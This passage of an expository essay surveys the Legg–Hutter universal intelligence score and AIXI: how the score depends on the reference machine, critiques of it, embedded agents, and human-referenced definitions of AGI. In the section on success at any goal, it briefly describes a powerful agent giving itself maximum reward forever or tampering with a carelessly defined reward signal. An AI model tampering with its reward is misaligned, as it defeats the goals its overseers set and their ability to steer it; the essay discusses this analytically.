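- For any fixed AIXI, there is a version of the score on which it gets at most ε while the best agent gets at least 1 − ε.
- For any computable policy, there is a version of the score on which it comes within ε of the maximum.

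The first result takes a look-up table that scores close to the minimum and uses a dogmatic prior to make AIXI follow it. The third means that a policy of doing nothing can score close to the maximum. The dogmatic prior does this by lowering the score of every other policy, so the maximum may itself be low.

Leike and Hutter's version of the score uses different discounting and a wider class of environments than the original, but the original score probably has the same problem, because Hibbard's proof depends on neither change. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, also adapted the dogmatic prior to classes that do not contain the blend. He paired each environment with a copy that stops giving reward if the agent departs from a given policy. The copy never gives more reward than the environment it is based on, so it also stays within the 2007 cap on total reward.

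Another of Leike and Hutter's machines restores the no-free-lunch result. Suppose there are two actions and only the first m rounds count. Every program on this machine starts with an m-bit key, which determines the rounds in which the machine swaps the agent's two actions. All keys have the same length and therefore the same weight. Whatever the agent does, every sequence of actions is equally likely to reach the environment, so all agents get the same score.

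Pareto optimality does not depend on the weights, but it cannot be used to rank agents instead, because every agent is Pareto optimal. If two agents' values differ in any environment, each must therefore do better than the other in some environment. By Hibbard's result, for each of those environments there is a universal machine on which that environment decides the ranking, so no ranking of such agents holds on every universal machine. Restricting the class to simpler environments does not necessarily help, since those in Leike and Hutter's proof need only a finite number of states.

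### Looking for a natural machine

Nobody would choose these machines for a real test, but a rule that excludes them is hard to state. Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the machine's number of states and symbols, and *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) mentions picking the machine with the fewest states. Such a limit would probably exclude a machine with chess built in, because the rules of chess take many states or symbols to encode. It may not exclude a machine built around a single forbidden first action. The count also depends on the type of Turing machine, so the limit doesn't fully settle which reference machine to use.

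Another proposal is to pick a trusted machine and accept only machines with short translators to and from it. Leike and Hutter calculated the translator lengths for their own examples of bad machines. With an ε of 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only seven extra bits to run the trusted machine's programs. The translator in the other direction has to describe the trusted machine and the chosen policy, but a policy like "do nothing" has a short description. A strict limit on translator length might therefore still admit a harmful machine. Someone would also have to choose the trusted machine.

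A more limited rule requires symmetry between reward and punishment. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) allows negative rewards and considers machines on which reversing the sign of every reward an agent receives also reverses the sign of its score. On such machines, as in AIQ, any agent that ignores its rewards scores 0, so an agent can't get a high score by doing nothing. But a symmetric machine could still give most of its weight to chess and a version of chess with the rewards reversed.

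In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to derive the weights of the machines from the machines themselves. He imagined a process in which computers randomly emulate one another, and an emulation is more likely when the program needed for it is shorter. Unnatural computers should be hard to emulate, so they would come up rarely. If the share of time spent on each computer settled to a fixed value, that share would be a natural weight that did not depend on any starting choice. Müller proved that this never happens when all computers are included. He suggested that every other attempt would fail for the same reason, although limiting the set of computers might reduce the problem in some situations.

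Averaging over all universal machines does not remove the choice. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) proves that, for prediction, any such average with computable positive weights is the same as the universal prior of some single machine. Choosing the weights is therefore another way of choosing a machine. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) calls identifying natural universal machines the most important open problem in the field and probably also the hardest.

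### Training, or choosing a machine on purpose

Legg and Veness argue that a very powerful agent such as AIXI will score highly on any reference machine if it can first train on sample environments from that machine. This may work when the agent only starts with the wrong expectations. In the example with the forbidden first action, AIXI could learn during training that a gives no reward. But an AIXI with a dogmatic prior would follow its policy during training too, and so learn nothing about the alternatives. Leike notes that such agents can learn enough if their experience comes from a different policy that explores more. Legg and Veness accept that the choice of machine still matters for weaker agents.

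Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of machine may matter in practice, even though researchers often treat it as irrelevant in the limit. They suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximate universal predictor or agent on it. Young's results support this approach for prediction, because the universal predictor's total excess error over a predictor that knows the true source of the data stays below a fixed limit. The average excess error therefore falls to zero as the data grow. For an agent, the data would also have to show what happens after actions that the agent would not have taken. People would still have to decide which sources are interesting, and that decision would partly replace the choice of machine.

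Others would choose a machine that suits our world. Legg and Veness point out that a machine resembling Lisp, a programming language built around lists, would give more weight to environments that lists describe compactly. One resembling Prolog, a language of logical rules, would favour environments with a logical structure. A more complex machine could include three-dimensional space and elementary physics, and at the extreme each challenge would be as probable in the test as in real life, but such machines are much harder to build. Hibbard recommends an ordinary programming language with numerical actions and observations, because people describe the physical world with numbers and numbers make similar situations easier to recognise. *Extending Universal Intelligence Models with Formal Notion of Representation* (2013) treats the dependence on the machine as an advantage, because the choice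 of machine can build in prior information and so reduce the training data an agent needs.

Using such a machine would make the score a better guide to how useful an agent is. It would also mean giving up part of the original aim, because Legg and Hutter based their measure on computation to avoid defining intelligence relative to any species or culture.

The remaining option is to accept that the score is relative. Leike and Hutter, citing a 2014 paper by Peter Sunehag and Hutter, conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the machine. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* suggests that this could even be an advantage, because there are many kinds of intelligence. To measure chess intelligence, for example, a tester could use a machine on which chess environments are the easiest to program. This position is consistent, but it gives up the single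 scale that Legg and Hutter wanted, because anyone comparing the intelligence of two agents would have to say which machine the comparison used.

### What happens on ordinary machines

The proofs of Hibbard and of Leike and Hutter show that no theorem can guarantee that rankings stay the same on all universal machines. They do not show that the ranking of two real agents would change from one common programming language to another. The machines in the proofs have a particular environment or policy built in, and a language designed for general use is unlikely to have a built-in rule that gives an agent zero reward for departing from one policy.

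Legg and Veness expected the choice of machine to matter in practice, but not enough to rule out a useful test. Their AIQ results fit this, since small changes to the BF machine did not change the order of the agents. But the altered machines were still versions of BF, so the constants c and d between them were probably small. Scoring the same agents on a Lisp-like machine and a Prolog-like one would be a harder test of their expectation.

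## What the score leaves out, and its use in defining AGI

Even if everyone agreed on a reference machine, people could still doubt that an agent with a high Legg–Hutter score is intelligent. Critics have challenged almost every part of the formula.

### Computing resources

Υ depends only on which actions an agent chooses, so two agents that choose the same actions get the same score, even if one takes a second per move and the other a billion years. Pei Wang, by contrast, defined intelligence in 1995 as the ability to adapt "with insufficient knowledge and resources". AIXI would hardly meet that definition, because it needs unlimited computing power.

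Legg and Hutter reply that a clause about resources is either superfluous or wrong. If every real agent has limited resources, the clause adds nothing. If someone invented a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the machines built on it were intelligent. People also don't normally judge intelligence relative to the resources it uses. A rat that learned and solved problems as well as a human would not count as more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller. Legg and Hutter treat efficiency as a separate quantity, the amount of intelligence per unit of computation.

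One chess program may beat another at a second per move and lose to it at an hour per move. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, the same program with a different time limit is a different agent, so each version has a definite score. But the program itself has no score unless the time limit is specified.

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how far it has to generalise. If two systems reach the same skill, the one that started with less knowledge and needed less practice is more intelligent. Υ partly reflects practice, because an agent that learns slowly misses early rewards. But it makes no allowance for prior knowledge, so an agent gets full credit for solutions that its programmer built in. To correct for this as Chollet proposes,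 a tester must find a way to measure what a system knew beforehand. Chollet also ties every measure to a range of tasks and would compare general AI with humans, so he gives up a scale that covers all possible agents.

### Behaviour without understanding

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that converses by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. It could pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging text, yet it seems to have no intelligence. The objection applies directly to Υ, because a large enough table can score almost as high as AIXI. John Searle's "Chinese room", from 1980, makes a similar point about understanding, using a person who knows no Chinese but produces fluent-looking answers by following written rules for handling the symbols.

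Legg and Hutter accept both descriptions but deny that either matters. If an agent succeeds in a huge range of environments, they "simply do not care" whether it uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. They argue that Υ already reflects any improvement that understanding makes to performance in a well-defined situation, and that understanding with no measurable effect is irrelevant to their aim of building powerful and flexible machines. They say the same of consciousness and emotion, without denying that these exist.

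This is consistent, but it settles the question by choosing a purpose. By Chollet's definition, Block's machine would have almost no intelligence, because it starts with every answer and never acquires a skill. The two sides agree about what the machine can do, but not about whether its origins should affect how intelligent we consider it.

### Simple environments and hard problems

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that Υ favours agents that do well in simple environments. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but those at or below 100 bits almost completely determine the score. Each complex environment has a tiny weight, but there are extremely many of them, so the simple environments' exact share of the score depends on the reference machine.

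Hibbard made a related point in 2009, although the reviewers of his paper discouraged it. Occam's razor favours short programs when an agent is looking for one that explains its observations. Υ instead uses programs as the environments that test the agent. Longer programs make harder tests, so arguably they should count for more. The weights cannot keep rising with length, since their total must stay finite, but a tester could give the most weight to programs of some moderate length.

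Legg and Hutter respond that a complex environment is not necessarily difficult. They call a problem difficult if even its simplest good solution is complex. They weight environments by complexity because an agent applies Occam's razor to its hypotheses about the environment, not to possible solutions.

This defence does not show that an environment with a short program can be difficult, and by their own standard such an environment hardly can be. Suppose a short program runs for a fixed number of rounds. An agent can contain a copy of that program, simulate every possible sequence of actions and choose the best. The agent's program is only slightly longer than the environment's, so the environment has a simple solution.

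Such environments can still be hard for real machines. A short program can display the product of two enormous prime numbers and reward the agent for finding the factors. A short program can also solve the problem by trying every possible divisor, but the search could outlast the universe. Solving this problem raises an agent's Υ, so the short environments are a tougher test than Hibbard's remark suggests. The difficulty comes from running time, which Legg and Hutter left out of the definition.

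### The appeal to Occam's razor

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski say they know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be real. They also find the word "simplicity" vague and object to choosing one hypothesis when several fit the evidence.

Kolmogorov complexity removes the vagueness once someone has chosen a reference machine. AIXI also avoids the last complaint, because it keeps every hypothesis that fits its observations. But it gives those hypotheses different weights, and the weights matter most where the data cannot distinguish between them. In the US Current Population Survey, for example, more than 40% of the answers about income are missing. The collected answers would look the same whether the people who withheld their income earn more or less than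 those who reported it. A larger survey with the same response rate would not help. An agent that relied on simplicity might assume that the two groups were alike because that hypothesis takes fewer bits to state, even though nothing in the data supports the assumption.

Dominitz and Manski prefer to start by ruling out any option that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. They hold that there is no single best rule for choosing among the remaining options. Without such a rule, a tester has no agreed way to reduce performance across environments to one number.

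Legg and Hutter's argument from IQ tests is evidence about what people call intelligent, so it supports the weights as part of a definition whether or not the world is simple. It gives no reason to expect that agents with high scores will do well in the actual world.

### One scale for all tasks

A tester who adds up results from different environments must assume that the results fit on one scale. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) associates this assumption with "intelligence realism", the view that intelligence is a single capacity that different systems have to different degrees. Pluralists believe that there are many capacities, each tied to a particular context, and that no common standard can rank them.

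Desert ants illustrate the dispute. An ant tracks the distance and direction it has walked and calculates a route home. This suits a featureless desert but would work badly in a forest, where landmarks are more useful. A realist would say that animals in both places solve the same problem, finding a route under uncertainty, by different means. Pluralists answer that only an outside observer sees a common problem. But Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that if every strategy that works in its own setting is intelligent, then every species that has survived is intelligent, and the word no longer distinguishes anything.

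The formula does not require full realism. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) defines generality as average performance over a distribution of tasks, without assuming any underlying capacity that explains the performance. Υ has this form, with the universal prior as the distribution, so a pluralist could accept it as a measure of generality but refuse to call it intelligence.

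Υ is an average, so it also doesn't show where an agent fails. Of two systems with the same average, one might fail at trivial tasks and the other only at the hardest. Dhar and colleagues therefore want evaluations to record how success changes with difficulty. They count a system as more general if it succeeds reliably up to some level of difficulty and then declines cleanly.

### An agent outside its world

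In Legg and Hutter's framework, the agent and the environment only exchange signals. An environment can imitate death by stopping all reward, but it cannot damage the agent or rewrite its program. *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this the duality or "anvil" problem. A real robot has to avoid anvils that might fall on its computer. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed a solution in which the agent is part of the universe's state, for example as the contents of a robot's memory, and the universe's laws determine what happens to it.

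AIXI considers every computable environment but is not itself computable, so none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains AIXI. If two AIXI agents interacted, neither could represent the other correctly.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues including Hutter, changes the agent's hypotheses to whole universes that contain the agent. The agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations. So that these universes can also contain other agents of the same kind, the paper uses reflective oracles, which are hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. The resulting class of hypotheses still includes every computable universe. When the true universe is in the class, the agents' predictions converge to the truth, and several such agents can predict one another consistently.

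This can change how the agents act. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. When a standard agent plays against an exact copy of itself, it treats the copy's choice as independent of its own and defects. Meulemans and colleagues' agent treats its own choice as evidence of what the copy will do, so it cooperates. Decision theorists have long disputed whether this is rational, and Meulemans and colleagues side with those who say it is.

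Their work addresses the gap in AIXI's hypotheses, but Υ still uses environments that do not contain the agent. A replacement for Υ would need a way to compare two agents in the same world, which is easy when testers can describe the world without either agent but much harder when each agent is part of it.

### Success at any goal

Υ covers every computable way of giving reward. Suppose one environment rewards curing patients and another rewards poisoning them, and their shortest programs are equally long. Equal success in either adds the same amount to the score. A high score is therefore evidence that an agent can pursue many goals, but not that it will pursue good ones. Ignoring whether goals are good is reasonable in a definition of intelligence, since people call some criminals intelligent, but it makes the score unusable as a measure of safety.

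Legg and Hutter note that a perfect agent with complete control over its rewards could give itself the maximum reward forever, which they compare to taking drugs. They avoid this by placing the reward in the environment. In a physical machine, however, the reward passes through hardware that the agent might reach. *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* warns that an agent with a high score and a carelessly defined reward would be inclined to tamper with that reward.

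Genewein and colleagues point out that the measure's class of tasks includes all computable cooperative tasks, so in principle maximising the score does not produce a superintelligence that can only act alone. But the class also includes tasks that reward exploiting others. Genewein and colleagues accept that building cooperative systems in practice will probably take careful design of training and evaluation.

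### AGI, superintelligence and AIXI on one line

Genewein and colleagues, who include both Legg and Hutter, published *From AGI to ASI* in June 2026 and revised it in November. The paper uses AGI to mean a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and ASI, or artificial superintelligence, to mean one that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything people do. Its example is a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better than this group, perhaps while working ten times faster. The limits on time and technology matter because without them the experts could build an ASI and have it solve the problem.

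AIXI is the theoretical limit above both AGI and ASI. Genewein and colleagues argue that, because the Legg–Hutter score is a continuum, they do not need exact thresholds for either, as long as the two differ significantly in score. They also say that their use of the score is "not literal". The formula gives them the continuum and its endpoint but not the two thresholds, which they set by comparison with people. Nobody knows the Υ of a median human or of ten thousand experts.

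The thresholds may not fit the continuum. Most tasks that people care about take long programs to describe, so on an ordinary reference machine they add almost nothing to Υ. A system could outperform every research institute and raise its score less by doing so than by mastering a few coin-guessing games. In the small experiment with people and Q-learning, neither had a significantly higher score. Genewein and colleagues suggest that researchers could restrict the class to tasks of current or future human interest. A strict limit would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees. A gentler option is to make such tasks more probable, for instance by changing the reference machine, so that the score reflects human interests by design.

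Genewein and colleagues also warn against comparing AIXI with a trained language model. AIXI is a learning algorithm, so the proper comparison is with a model's architecture and training procedure, judged by average performance over its lifetime. Alternatively, researchers could compare the trained model with an AIXI that has received the same training data. The formula, however, accepts a trained model as an agent and credits it for whatever it learned before the test, which Chollet objects to.

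### Definitions tied to human performance

Legg has also helped develop definitions of AGI that don't use the formula. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), he coined the term "artificial general intelligence" in 2001, unaware that Mark Gubrud had already used it. In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris, Legg and others at Google DeepMind presented Levels of AGI, which ranks systems by comparing them with skilled adults. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) summarises the six levels, which run from 0 (no AI) to 5 (a system that outperforms all humans). A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults and a "Virtuoso" at least the 99th. Genewein and colleagues equate their AGI with the "Competent" level, but the median skilled adult is a higher standard than the median human at tasks most people never learn.

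The levels record performance and generality separately. Calling Deep Blue a narrow Virtuoso is more informative than giving its very low Υ. Testers can also measure a percentile wherever suitable tests of people exist. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) describes the framework as deflationary, at least at first, because Morris and colleagues mainly want a common language for comparing models and are willing to revise their definition. But the scale ends once a system outperforms every human, so it cannot distinguish an ASI from AIXI, and a percentile is meaningless for a task that no human can do.

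*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI more specifically, as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from over a century of human cognitive test data. Ten abilities, including reasoning, mathematics, working memory and speed, count for 10% each, and a total of 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

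These figures show where a system falls short, which Υ cannot do. But the equal weights are a choice, and so is taking an average. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that strength in one ability can hide a complete failure in another. Fourati replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages of the ten scores s:

AGI(p) = (average of s^p)^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and lower values of p penalise weak abilities more. Fourati gives GPT-5 58% on the ordinary average, but its result falls to 24% when averaged over all p from −1 to 1. The exact number means little because it depends on how Fourati handles GPT-5's zero for memory, which would otherwise make every average with p at or below 0 equal zero. Fourati replaces the zero with a tiny positive number, which gives 16% at p = 0, but replacing it with 1% would give about 39%. The underlying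 objection is still sound, and it also applies to Υ, a weighted sum in which success in one environment can make up for failure in another.

In 2007 Legg and Hutter criticised the use of human intelligence tests on machines because the tests are built around human abilities and assume that the test-taker is not just a collection of programs written to answer IQ questions. Hendrycks and colleagues reduce the problem of purpose-built programs by specifying kinds of task instead of a fixed set of questions, so developers cannot just prepare for known items. They accept the focus on human abilities because they set out to define human-level AI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises this type of definition for its precise comparison group, but notes that it does not specify whether success in response to prompts is enough.

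In interviews, Legg has used the term "minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can do at least the cognitive tasks that people typically can. Taken strictly, this definition excludes any system that fails at even one cognitive task that most people can do, however well it does on others. Critics need only find one such task to show that a system doesn't qualify, so they don't need a formula. But the test depends on what people happen to find easy, so an agent could fail it and still have a higher Υ than any human.
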